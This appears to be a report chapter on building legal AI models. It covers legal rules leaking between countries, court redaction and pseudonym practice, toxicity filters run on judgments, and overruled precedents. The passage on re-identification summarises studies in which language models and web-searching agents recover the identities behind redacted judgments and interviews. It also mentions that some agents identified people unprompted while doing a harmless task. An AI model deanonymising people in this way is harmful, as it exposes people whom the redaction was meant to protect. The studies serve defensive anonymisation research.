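Training on cases in other languages helped the model most with Italian. It did better on Italian cases after training on 57,000 German and French cases than after training on the 3,000 Italian ones available. German and French already had plenty of cases, and the model did about ten points worse in those languages when its training left out cases in the same language.

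Training on the Indian cases alone gave an average score only about five points above that of always predicting dismissal. Adding them to the Swiss cases raised the average by 0.7 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. Niklaus and colleagues think having more cases probably helped more than any similarity between the two legal systems.

These models can also do poorly on a different area of law within the same country. One trained only on Swiss civil-law cases scored 45.5 on Swiss criminal cases, which was worse than the Indian result. The model may be learning which kinds of appeal tend to succeed, and that differs between areas of law as well as between countries. Neither result shows whether it learned any rule of conduct, because an appeal can fail for procedural reasons.

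The more recent *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) studies models that score other models' answers, trained mainly on criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria. The training improved one model's results by 16.2 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about American housing statutes, but by only 4.3 points on American bar exam questions, which involve more complicated facts and competing conclusions. This is probably because checking an answer against a legal text is much the same task in both countries, while reasoning about a bar exam problem depends more on American law.

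### Translating words and moving rules

Machine translation worked in the Swiss experiment partly because Swiss speakers of different languages live under the same law. An Italian judgment translated into German describes law that applies to its German-speaking Swiss readers, but even an accurate English translation of a German judgment would teach a Californian a rule that California does not have.

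Sometimes the translation also changes the rule. In German law, a contract that needs parental approval is *schwebend unwirksam*, or provisionally ineffective, until the parents decide. A translator might use the more familiar English term "voidable", which is the Californian concept. But a voidable contract is binding until someone cancels it, while a provisionally ineffective one is not yet binding. If neither the teenager nor the parents do anything, the membership is binding in California but not in Germany.

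If parents approve a minor's purchase, the contract is generally binding in Germany, but in California the minor can usually still cancel it. A developer who translates training documents should therefore keep the original legal term beside the translation and record the country whose law the document applies.

### Separate models, labels or retrieval

To keep rules apart, a developer can train a separate model for each jurisdiction, as the Korean and Chinese teams did, and choose documents and tests for that legal system. But the cost of training and updating grows with every country, and small jurisdictions may have too little text, as with the 3,000 Italian-language cases. Separate models may also still mix legal systems, because a developer may start from an existing general model, as LegalOne's did, and such a model may already have learned foreign law from the web. A dispute between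 a German buyer and a Californian seller would need two models and some way to choose between them.

A single model trained on documents from several countries can apply what it learns from one country's law to another's. The developer puts a label in front of each training document, such as "Germany, federal statute, in force from 2002", and supplies the same kind of label when somebody uses the model. The label should record the jurisdiction separately from the language, and for federal countries it should name the state. This costs much less than training many models, but somebody has to produce accurate labels, and the labels may have no effect when one country's examples greatly outnumber another's.

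With retrieval, software searches a collection of local law when a user asks a question and gives the relevant passages to the model. Yang and colleagues built a retrieval system that identifies the jurisdiction and then searches only that country's sources. Developers can add a new statute without retraining the model, and users can check the retrieved passages. But someone has to maintain a collection for every country, and each answer takes longer. If the search misses an exception, the model may confidently state the general rule. Retrieval also cannot find unwritten customs.

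For most developers, a mixed model with labels and retrieval is probably the best choice. The Australian experiment suggests that skill at reading a supplied rule transfers fairly well between countries, so it makes sense to train that skill on many legal systems and provide the local rule separately. A single-country model is easier to justify where one legal system has abundant text and all the users live under it.

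All three approaches depend on knowing which law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the law of the place where the system operates, where its developer is based or where the people it affects live. They suggest that a system could use location data or contract terms to identify the applicable law, and that developers should test how accurately it does so.

Current chatbots often make this choice without telling the user. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. They used each prompt in English and Chinese with three kinds of instruction, which produced 2,520 responses. When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5 per cent of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3 per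 cent of responses to Chinese prompts. All seven models, whether American or Chinese, showed the same pattern.

The prompts were bare phrases, and real users often give more clues about where they live. But the finding is still a good reason not to infer a user's country from their language. A Chinese speaker in Toronto needs Canadian rules. If her location is unclear, a chatbot should ask, or at least state which country its answer is about.

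### Detecting the wrong country's rule

An ordinary accuracy test shows that an answer is wrong but not where the error came from. To find out, a tester needs facts that lead to a different answer under each country's law. The rules being compared should address the same practical problem, even if they have different names. Comparative lawyers call this approach functionalism, and *Place Matters* (2025) uses it to compare how often models invent law for different places.

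The membership case works well if it is changed so that the 16-year-old lives mainly on his own wages. Chinese law then treats him as an adult for this purpose, so the contract binds him. In Germany he generally still needs his parents' consent, unless they have let him use the money freely. In California he can usually cancel. If a tester asks about Germany and the model answers "he can cancel whenever he likes", the tester can be fairly sure that it has applied California's rule.

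With enough such questions, the tester can count whose rule each answer matches. These figures are invented:

| Law the question asks about | German rule | Californian rule | Chinese rule | No country's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 3 | 90 | 1 | 6 |
| China | 9 | 12 | 72 | 7 |

The model gets 30 of the 100 German questions wrong, and in 22 of those it applies another country's rule, usually California's. Better labels or retrieval might fix those 22 errors, while the other eight suggest that the model needs to learn more law. The tester should then repeat the questions in other languages. If the model applies Californian law to Germany more often when the question is in English, it is probably inferring the country from the language.

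Yang and colleagues built a similar test with 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany. In one task, the model picks the option that gives the correct set of conclusions for all three places. In a harder task, it has to match each place to its own conclusion from a list. Models often succeeded at the first task but failed at the second, so using only the first can hide a model's confusion about which conclusion belongs to which place.

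The benchmark may be too easy because of how its questions were checked. A question was kept only if three leading models independently agreed on the answer and cited the right law, and two legally trained reviewers then checked it. This removes many faulty questions, but also sound ones that any of the three models got wrong, which could include the cases where models are most likely to apply the wrong country's law. A developer should therefore add some questions that local lawyers have written and checked, without filtering them through models first.

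## Names and private facts: what court redaction can teach

Countries also differ over whether a judgment should name the people in it. An American judgment usually names a woman who sues her employer, while a German court removes her name before publishing. Court records therefore contain many examples of redaction (removing or covering details before publication) and pseudonymity (replacing a person's name with initials or an invented name). A developer can use these examples to clean training data or teach a model when to withhold a name.

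### Fixed rules

Rule 5.2 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists certain details and limits how much of each a filing in a federal civil lawsuit may show.

| Detail | What the filing may include |
|---|---|
| Social security or taxpayer number | The last four digits |
| Birth date | The year |
| Name of a child | The initials |
| Financial account number | The last four digits |

The matching rule for criminal cases, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reproduces, also limits home addresses to the city and state. Software can find most of these details by their format, but it cannot tell from a name alone that someone is a child. Henderson and colleagues point out that the ban on birth dates applies even when the date is already public, and they conclude that text from open web pages may need redaction too.

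The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania warns litigants that they, not the court, are responsible for redacting their filings. Someone who files her own birth date unredacted, and not under seal, gives up the redaction rule's protection for it. A birth date in a filing therefore does not show that a judge thought it harmless.

These rules vary within the United States. Alabama based its rule on the federal one but left out the limits on birth dates and children's names. The committee comments in *Chapter 3 · Pleadings and Motions* explain that many state filings need this information, for example to work out when child support ends. The federal list may also change. AAJ's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Privacy Rules* (2025), a comment from an association of trial lawyers, describes a review that began in 2022. The review has covered proposals to redact social security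 numbers completely and to replace children's initials with pseudonyms. Initials offer little protection if the same document names the child's parents.

### Rules that depend on the case

According to the official note to Rule 5.2, which PACER reproduces, the rule's list of details to redact is not meant to be complete. A judge can order people to redact other details, such as a driver's licence number, or can seal a document so the public cannot read it. In Social Security and immigration lawsuits, the judges' opinions are online, but the public can read most filings only at the courthouse, so a corpus collected from the internet will contain few of them.

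Adults who want to hide their names usually have to persuade a judge. In a 2025 case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah noted that federal rules require a complaint to name every party and that none expressly allows an adult to sue under a pseudonym. The plaintiffs wanted to use initials because the evidence covered a child's mental health and behaviour. A judge had told them to give their full names or ask for permission.

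Federal appeal courts have developed different tests for such requests. The court in Richmond listed five factors in 1993, the one in New York listed ten in 2008, and the one in Boston described four kinds of exceptional case in 2022. Judges commonly ask how sensitive the subject is, whether naming the plaintiff could lead to harm, whether she is a child, and whether secrecy would be unfair to the defendant. They weigh the answers against the public's interest in open courts. If the patient in the earlier example sued her clinic as "Jane Doe", she could argue that using her name would spread the fact she went to court to protect. A judge would probably find this argument more persuasive if the clinic treated addiction than if it was a dental practice.

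The U.S. Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, publishes some of its rulings as precedents. Some of these rulings use a full name, and others have a title such as "Matter of A-B-C-". A federal regulation restricts the disclosure of information about asylum claims, since a government that persecuted someone might otherwise learn where she is and what she said. The U.S. Labor Department has avoided naming injured workers in the decisions it has posted online since August 2006, and has said that no law requires this.

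The table is based mainly on the comparison by Henderson and colleagues.

| Courts | Adults in civil cases | Adults accused of crimes | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Named unless a judge allows a pseudonym | Named, and courts almost never remove the case from public view | Initials in filings; juvenile criminal records are confidential |
| Canadian | Named unless a judge orders otherwise | Named; offenders can later apply to have their criminal record set aside | Youth criminal records are confidential |
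| Chinese | Named in most published cases | Named in most published cases | Juvenile criminal records are not public |
| German | Names removed | Names removed; most criminal records expire after a set period | Names removed; access to criminal records is very limited |

In Canada, someone who asks a court for secrecy must show that openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest, that the order is necessary, and that its benefits outweigh its harm. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada applied this test to the estate files of a murdered couple and refused to seal them. In some published cases, such as inheritance disputes, Chinese courts keep the surname and replace the given name with a character that means roughly "a certain".

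Practice also varies within the European Union. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) state in *Anonymity at Risk* that EU data-protection law made anonymising judgments mandatory. Irish courts, however, still routinely publish litigants' names. Dutch courts replace them with neutral words such as "plaintiff", according to *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025). In 2021, German courts were publishing barely 1 per cent of their judgments. Nyffenegger and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because courts fear liability for names they fail to remove. If so, privacy rules add to the selection effect by reducing the number of published judgments as well as the details in them.

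The fixed rules are similar enough across countries for a developer to apply them to a whole corpus. Nearly every legal system in the comparison protects children's identities, and none normally publishes account numbers, identity numbers or full birth dates. The rules on adults' names conflict, so each judgment needs a country label here too.

### Predicting pseudonyms in immigration appeals

Henderson and colleagues tested in three studies whether *Pile of Law* contains patterns that reflect such rules. In the first, they labelled each published immigration appeal as pseudonymous or not by its title. They split each decision into paragraphs and hid words that referred to the applicant, such as "respondent". They then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict from one paragraph whether the decision used a pseudonym.

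The model achieved an F1 score of about 80 per cent on paragraphs kept back from training. The formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision, the share of the model's pseudonym predictions that were correct, and R is recall, the share of pseudonymous paragraphs that it found. How impressive 80 per cent is depends on how common pseudonyms were. If two-thirds of the paragraphs came from pseudonymous decisions, a program that always predicted a pseudonym would have a precision of 67 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which also gives an F1 of 80. The labels are crude as well. A paragraph that only sets out the deadline for an appeal gets the same label as one describing torture, if both come from the same decision.

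To find out what influenced the model, the team took short online biographies, hid the names and pronouns, and added a sentence at the start of each. Sentences about seeking asylum or experiencing torture made the model more likely to predict a pseudonym, while sentences about criminal offences made it less likely to. This fits the asylum regulation, which restricts disclosure but makes an exception for criminal proceedings. But the model might also be more likely to predict a pseudonym in the biography of a journalist who writes about torture.

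The team also looked for words that predicted pseudonyms. Because the board's practice had changed over the years, they used a method designed to separate a word's influence from that of the year. They kept the 100 strongest terms, removed any that appeared in only one case, and grouped the rest by reading them in context. "Killings" came from asylum claims, and "safeguard" from cases about whether someone was mentally fit to take part in proceedings. But the list also included many general legal words, which the team took as a sign of remaining confounding. Such a word may predict a pseudonym only because it is common in a certain type of case or in one official's writing, even if it has nothing to do with privacy.

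Some of the words that predicted pseudonyms concerned crime, such as "building" and "occupied", which came from burglary cases. In the biographies, however, sentences about crime had the opposite effect. Perhaps these burglary cases also involved a fear of torture or doubts about mental fitness. The conflict between the two results is a good reason not to read either as a rule about offenders.

### "Jane Doe" and a hundred other names

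For the second study, the team collected about 500 paragraphs containing "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe" from American court opinions. They made 100 copies of each and replaced the pseudonym with names drawn at random according to how common they were in the 1990 census. They then compared the BERT model they had trained on *Pile of Law* with an ordinary BERT model, without training either on this task.

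They measured how probable each version of the text was according to a model. The usual method is to hide one word at a time, take the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden word, and add up the results. The "Jane Doe score" is the total for the pseudonymous version minus the total for a version with an ordinary name. In the genuine pseudonym cases, the law-trained model's score was about 3 points higher than the ordinary model's. If the points are natural logarithms, the law-trained model weighted "Jane Doe" over another name roughly 20 times more heavily than the ordinary model did.

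A model trained on thousands of court opinions might predict "Jane Doe" everywhere. To check, the team repeated the test on the online biographies, where a pseudonym would be out of place. The law-trained model also favoured "Jane Doe" slightly more there, but its advantage in the court paragraphs remained after they allowed for this.

The biographies are a weak comparison because they differ from court opinions in style as well as sensitivity. The model might prefer "Jane Doe" in any paragraph that reads like a judgment. Paragraphs from contract disputes in which people used their real names would test this better. The law-trained model also had its own vocabulary, so the two models may split a surname such as "Kowalczyk" into different numbers of pieces, which would affect the totals.

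### Doctors' names in two agencies' decisions

In the third study, the team ran decisions on veterans' benefits and on compensation for injured federal workers, both of which discuss people's disabilities, through software that finds details protected by HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. HIPAA does not bind either agency. The study did not test a language model's judgement.

| Detail the software found | Labor Department decisions | Veterans' decisions |
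|---|---|---|
| Name of a medical facility | 100% | 96% |
| Name of a physician | About 26% | 0.36% |

It also found dates in 99 per cent of the decisions. Henderson and colleagues think the difference in physicians' names reflects the public interest in holding doctors accountable. They note that physician fraud is more common in workers' compensation programmes, while the veterans' board relies on government-employed doctors.

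There are simpler explanations. One agency's staff may write "Dr Smith" where the other's write "the examiner", in which case nobody has redacted anything. A regulation also requires the veterans' board to remove personal identifiers before publication. And the percentages measure only what the software found, so it may have missed names in an unfamiliar form. Someone would need to compare the published decisions with the originals to learn how many names the agencies removed, and why.

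### Building and checking a filter

Henderson and colleagues describe their experiments as demonstrations and expect the filters to need more work before anyone uses them on very different text. A developer who wanted to build a usable filter could take these steps.

1. Choose a legal system whose balance between openness and privacy suits the purpose, and separate its fixed rules from its contextual ones. Ordinary software can handle account numbers. Use a trained model only where the answer depends on the facts.

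2. Label the examples from judges' actual decisions about names. A real name on a judgment usually means that nobody asked for a pseudonym. An order granting or refusing such a request is better evidence, because a judge considered the question and often gave reasons. Hide the name or pseudonym in the text, so that the model cannot read off the answer.

3. Train on some cases and test on others. Keep all the paragraphs from one case together, or the model may recognise the case. Also test on decisions from later years. Set the filter to hide a name when in doubt if a mistake could put someone in danger.

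4. Change one fact at a time and see whether the prediction moves in the right direction. Include changes that should have no effect, such as a sentence about owning a bicycle, and some that use relevant words for an irrelevant reason, such as a sentence about a lawyer who handles asylum claims.

5. Count the errors separately for different groups of people. The average can hide a serious problem, as in this invented test of people whose names the filter should have hidden:

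| Surname | People | Names missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the training data | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Rare in the training data | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

A developer who saw only the 4 per cent would not know that the filter exposed people with rare surnames six times as often. The same check is worth doing by language, sex, type of case and whether the person had a lawyer.

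The filter must also leave enough facts for a model to learn from. *GuardianAgent* (2026) describes a system that redacts more heavily when the risk is higher. In one human-rights judgment, its milder version kept the year of each step in the applicants' appeal. The strictest version replaced every date with phrases such as "a specific date", so a model could not learn from it whether the applicants had appealed in time.

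### Missed names and inconsistent decisions

Courts' own redaction tools miss some names. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses software to suggest which words its staff should hide. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that an earlier project raised the software's recall from 83 to 93 per cent by pretraining the model on legal text. In a judgment with 30 details to hide, the software would still miss about two.

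In heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, the linguist Stephanie Evert reports that her team's system found about 99 per cent of names, addresses and birth dates in German district court judgments on rental and traffic law. Reaching that rate took careful training on exactly those kinds of judgment. In one judgment, the system missed every mention of a witness called Wiese, which is also the German word for "meadow".

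Evert argues that a final human check would not solve the problem, because people trust the software more as it improves and stop looking closely for the few names that are left. She says that people working by hand make even more mistakes than her system. She is defending her own team's work, and her results cover only some areas of law, but her point about attention is plausible. A developer who relies on human review should measure its accuracy by leaving known names in some test documents.

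Even when software finds every name in a court decision, it is hard to decide what else to hide. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) includes a human-rights judgment with the prisoner's name and nationality hidden. The text still shows that he was suing the Polish government, that his lawyer worked in Lublin and that the prison had classed him as a "dangerous detainee". The paper mainly addresses the risk that someone could paste an unusual phrase from such a document into a search engine and find the original.

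Another problem is that inconsistent practice puts contradictory examples into the training data. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that American courts apply the standards for sealing and pseudonyms inconsistently, and that people misuse them. An asylum seeker may appear under initials at the Board of Immigration Appeals and under her full name when she appeals to a federal court, though she is in the same danger. A model trained on both decisions could easily learn that which court is deciding matters more than the risk to her.

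### Identifying people after redaction

Hiding names in court judgments may not be enough to keep the parties anonymous. Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* reports on a University of Zurich team that built a database of more than 120,000 Swiss Supreme Court decisions and added other public records. In complaints involving pharmaceutical companies, the team identified the companies and medicines in 84 per cent of the judgments in less than an hour. But companies leave long public records, and the study did not identify individual people.

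Nyffenegger and colleagues tested whether language models could name people whose names had been redacted from court rulings. They gave several models 7,673 Swiss rulings from 2019, and the court checked the plausible guesses. The models correctly identified only one person, and the two that did so were small models trained on legal text. The team also tried GPT-4 on 50 of the most promising rulings, but it declined to guess.

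The result was very different when the models had newspaper articles. The team had linked seven rulings to press reports by hand, and gave GPT-4 the most relevant passages from a collection of these reports and 1,000 unrelated articles. It identified five of the seven people, but gave the full name in only one case. The researchers had chosen rulings they already knew to be identifiable, so this rate does not estimate the general risk. They concluded in 2023 that large-scale identification would take considerable resources. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited their finding that the risk was low for well-anonymised Swiss cases.

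Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used 127 redacted judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Their system searched a collection of documents for passages related to each hidden detail. A small language model then filled in the detail, and the system used each answer to help find the next.

| What the system could search | Names and other direct identifiers recovered | Indirect details recovered, such as dates and places |
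|---|---|---|
| Court summaries, legal reports and similar material | 5–8% | 11–16% |
| The same kind of search with the original judgments included | 67–82% | 34–55% |

The researchers call the second situation a worst case, but it can happen. The European Court of Human Rights normally publishes applicants' names, so the originals of these judgments are public. A court may also redact a judgment years after publishing it, when other people already have copies. A developer should therefore delete its old copies when a court issues a redacted version, and use that version instead.

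In 2026, researchers began testing AI agents that search the web by themselves. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used redacted interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published. With widely available tools and a few plain-language prompts, she linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, and in some cases to one person. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents only a few film ratings per person from a Netflix dataset. The agents identified 79.2 per cent of the people, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes identified people while doing a harmless task, without anyone asking them to.

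*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compares ways to prevent re-identification by AI agents, using 53 interviews that agents could already identify. After a standard tool removed names and similar details, agents could still identify 26 to 40 of them, depending on the model. The team's own method also rewrote revealing details, such as an unusual research topic, which reduced the number to between zero and seven. It kept about three-quarters of the information the team wanted to preserve for research.

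These agents worked on interviews and film ratings, so the results do not give a re-identification rate for court judgments. Many people in court cases never appear in the news, and a ruling on an unpaid invoice may contain little that anyone can search for. But in the Swiss experiment, researchers had to collect the newspaper articles by hand, and an agent can now do that itself, so the 2023 result is too old to rely on. A court or developer could repeat the experiment with a current agent and a sample of its own rulings, as long as someone who knows the real identities checks the answers.

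### Applying court rules to web text

A rule for publishing judgments balances a person's privacy against the public's need to see what courts do. The public has no such need when someone describes a neighbour's illness on a forum. The neighbour has had no warning, cannot ask a judge for a pseudonym and may not know that the post exists. The American court rules that Henderson and colleagues recommend as a minimum are too weak for such posts, because they would leave an adult neighbour's name in place.

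The German approach would remove too much, because a model trained on the web with every name removed could not learn who wrote a novel or who runs a government. Contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its context, suggests treating a novelist's name differently from a neighbour's. Some websites already have suitable rules. *Pile of Law*, for example, includes posts from a Reddit legal-advice forum whose moderators forbid identifying information.

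In practice, a fixed list also cannot cover everything that might identify someone in free text. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examines the European Commission's plan for anonymising Google search data before Google shares it with competitors. People type phone numbers and addresses in many irregular ways, and a filter broad enough to catch them all also removes many harmless searches. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymisation tools, similarly found that even the best ones had trouble with identifiers written in unusual ways. Court filings are easier to redact because lawyers usually write details such as birth dates in a standard form.

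A contextual filter trained on court decisions would also raise many false alarms on the web. Suppose it finds 80 per cent of the passages that need a pseudonym and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. If half the passages need one, its F1 score is 80 per cent. Now suppose only 1,000 in a million web passages need one. The filter would find 800 of them and wrongly flag 199,800 others, so more than 99 per cent of its warnings would be mistakes.

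A sensible compromise is to apply the fixed rules to web text, with broader patterns than courts need, and to use the contextual rules to identify subjects that deserve attention, such as asylum, sexual assault, children and medical treatment. The developer could then label a sample of real web pages on those subjects and train the filter on them as well as on court decisions. People should also be able to ask for the removal of text about themselves, as Henderson and colleagues suggest. Removal works best before training, because deleting a page from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

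## Offensive language and discredited decisions

A judgment may still contain insults after the names in it are hidden. Suppose a warehouse worker sues her employer, and the judge quotes in full the racial slur her supervisor called her. The supervisor used the word to insult her, but the judge repeats it as evidence, because whether the workplace was hostile depends on what the supervisor said. A program that deletes every document containing the word would also delete the ruling that his conduct was unlawful.

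Researchers disagree about whether the judge's sentence is "toxic", their usual word for offensive text. Some count only intentional insults, so they would not call it toxic. Others would, because they count any profanity, regardless of who writes it or why. A third group includes prejudice that speakers may not notice in themselves, as when someone asks a colleague where she is "originally" from.

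### What professional rules forbid

Henderson and colleagues report that professional rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom forbid judges and lawyers from using overtly biased language. Disciplinary bodies regularly punish those who use racist epithets, mostly for remarks made aloud or off the bench. Opposing lawyers also have a reason to complain about such language in written documents. The team therefore expects most epithets in modern judgments to be quotations, though it did not count them.

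The rules do much less about prejudice in polite language. The American Bar Association's model code for judges names negative stereotyping as a form of bias, but a stereotype is harder to prove than an epithet. Some lawyers think they have a duty to use stereotypes when it helps a client, for instance when defending someone accused of sexual assault. If a judge then disbelieves a woman because she waited a week before going to the police, the judgment may contain no offensive words, but an AI model could still learn from it to assume that women who wait are lying.

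A legal corpus also contains text by people who are not bound by these rules, such as members of Congress speaking at hearings. Some state statutes still use terms for minorities that people now find offensive, although Congress has replaced most of these terms in federal statutes.

### Four filters on Supreme Court opinions

Henderson and colleagues ran four toxicity filters on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions. Such filters score how likely a text is to be offensive, and developers use them to remove documents before training. They used profanity-check, Perspective (a service from Jigsaw, a Google unit), Detoxify, and a model released with ToxiGen, a dataset of prejudice often expressed without slurs.

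The team measured how far the filters agreed using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of sentences on which two filters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each of two filters flags 100 of 1,000 sentences, and they have 20 flagged sentences in common. They agree on 840 sentences, or 84 per cent, which sounds high. But two filters flagging 10 per cent at random would agree on 82 per cent, so κ is only 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11.

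Agreement between profanity-check and Perspective, measured by kappa, was very low but rose over time. The team attributes this to the filters performing poorly on old-fashioned language. Kappa also depends on how many sentences each filter flags, so changes in that number could explain part of the rise.

The other main result, which language cannot explain, is that on some of the filters, the share of sentences rated more than 50 per cent likely to be toxic rose sharply in civil-rights cases from 1950 to 1970. The Supreme Court was dismantling legal segregation in those years, and its opinions probably quoted or described the racist laws it was striking down. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, one sentence in 40 scored about 0.54 or more on Perspective.

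The team also published scores for single sentences from three cases. The sentence from *Hunter v. Erickson*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a city's obstacle to fair-housing laws, says that the majority does not need protection from discrimination. The sentence from *Loving v. Virginia* quotes the state law that made interracial marriage a crime, which the court struck down. The sentence from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* says that a free black person descended from slaves cannot be a citizen.

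| Sentence from | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter* (1969) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving* (1967) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* (1857) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Based on these scores, a developer who used the ToxiGen filter to delete every decision with a sentence above 0.6 would remove *Loving* and *Hunter* and keep *Dred Scott*. No threshold would catch the *Dred Scott* sentence without also catching the *Loving* one, because all four filters rate the *Loving* sentence as more toxic. These are single sentences that the team picked as illustrations, and other passages in *Dred Scott* might score higher. But they show that a filter can rate a quotation from a racist law as more toxic than a judge's own racist ruling.

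### What happens when the filter reads more text

One possible remedy is to give a filter more context. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that the ToxiGen filter rated most toxic, added up to two sentences on either side, and scored the longer passages. The average score fell by 55 to 57 percentage points, so a sentence that scored 95 per cent on its own would typically end up at about 39.

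Some of these drops in score corrected mistakes. One passage about public aid to religious schools, which most readers would find harmless, went from 0.77 to 0.01. In other cases the filter seems to have missed real prejudice. Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed segregated railway carriages, is famous for opposing segregation, but it also describes Chinese people as a race so different that the country did not let them become citizens. That remark scored 0.78 alone and 0.03 with the text around it.

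A likely reason is that the filter gives the whole passage one score, so several ordinary sentences outweigh an offensive one. Choosing the 5,000 highest-scoring sentences probably exaggerated the fall, because some of those scores will be high partly by chance, and almost any change to the text would lower them. Adding the same amount of unrelated text would have shown how much of the fall came from length alone.

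The length of the passages used in training also matters. Many models in 2022 could process at most 512 tokens at once. If a quoted racist speech fills most of that space, the model learns to continue the speech without the judge's response. Henderson and colleagues suggest stricter standards than the courts' in such cases, and think developers could relax them as models become able to process longer passages. Many current models can process a whole judgment, but developers still have to make sure the training program does not separate the quotation from the judge's response.

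### How newer moderation systems handle slurs

Perspective's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no help with moving to another service. After that, nobody will be able to recompute the Perspective scores in the table. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who relied on Perspective to measure toxicity.

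Many of its successors are language models that follow a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems and four general models on 300 social-media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs that some members of the insulted group have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. Agreement with annotators from those groups was poor (κ between −0.10 and 0.30). A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 per cent of the time, because that share of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt defined the two kinds of use.

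WildGuard, a system designed to check chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Google's ShieldGemma improved when the researchers added a sentence to its policy allowing reclaimed language, but its scores for abusive posts also fell, which made it more likely to miss them.

These results are discouraging, but they don't transfer directly to court judgments. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, which a short post may not reveal, while a judge quoting a slur normally uses quotation marks and names the speaker. The general models in the audit are also much weaker than today's best.

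Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, come closer to the judge's situation. They wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with one sentence using a slur against a woman and the other condemning the use of that slur. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93 per cent of the sentences correctly but only 82 per cent of the pairs. A leading language model labelled every sentence correctly, but its score is a best case because it had seen how the test was designed.

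The labels are also a problem for legal use. The main example of a misogynistic sentence only reports that someone called a woman a slur, as a judge would when recording the evidence. Yadav and Bhardwaj acknowledge that a few such items are borderline. A model with a perfect score on this test might therefore flag a judge's findings of fact.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services flagged too many posts that argued against hate speech and missed too much prejudice expressed without slurs. A developer who used them to filter a legal corpus could expect to lose civil-rights opinions and keep politely worded stereotypes.

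A more promising method uses a filter only to find suspicious sentences, then gives each one, with the paragraphs around it, to a capable language model. The model should identify whose words they are and whether the judge adopts them. In the warehouse case, the words are the supervisor's and the judge rejects them, so the passage stays. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which describes the dataset behind the audit of reclaimed slurs, has useful categories for labeling these passages, including quotation, counter-speech and discussion of the word itself. People should check a sample of the model's answers from each period, with extra attention to civil-rights cases.

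A developer who keeps the passage but hides the slur should use the same placeholder everywhere. Yadav and Bhardwaj examined an earlier dataset that marked hidden words with different codes, and a rule that checked only for these codes identified every misogynistic comment.

### How a model learns law that no longer applies

*Dred Scott* would be a bad guide to current norms even if its language were inoffensive. Legal systems often discard rules but rarely destroy the old documents. A later court may overrule a decision, declaring that courts should no longer follow it. A legislature may repeal a statute. A court may also strike down a statute as unconstitutional, and its words can then stay in the code for decades.

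Pretraining mixes documents from all these periods. Suppose courts apply a rule in 50 published decisions a year for 60 years. The highest court then overrules it, and courts publish 20 decisions a year applying the new rule over the next ten years. The corpus now has 3,000 decisions that follow the old rule and 200 that follow the new one. A model that simply learned the most common answer would give the wrong one, because 94 per cent of its examples are out of date. Dates and later criticism in the documents can help the model tell the old rule from the new one, but a user who asks whether something is allowed rarely mentions the year.

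Models may also fail to notice that a court has overruled an earlier decision. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later decision and asked which case or cases it overruled. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73 per cent correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5 71 per cent. GPT-5 scored 82 per cent for decisions since 1954 but only 35 per cent for those before 1882, of which there were only 17.

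The strict scoring gave no credit for naming only one of two overruled cases, and newer models may do better. The test also measures reading rather than what a model absorbs in training. But a model that overlooks an overruling in a document it has just been given probably can't be relied on to learn of it from one document among millions, so it is safer to supply information about which decisions have been overruled.

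### Citators and dates

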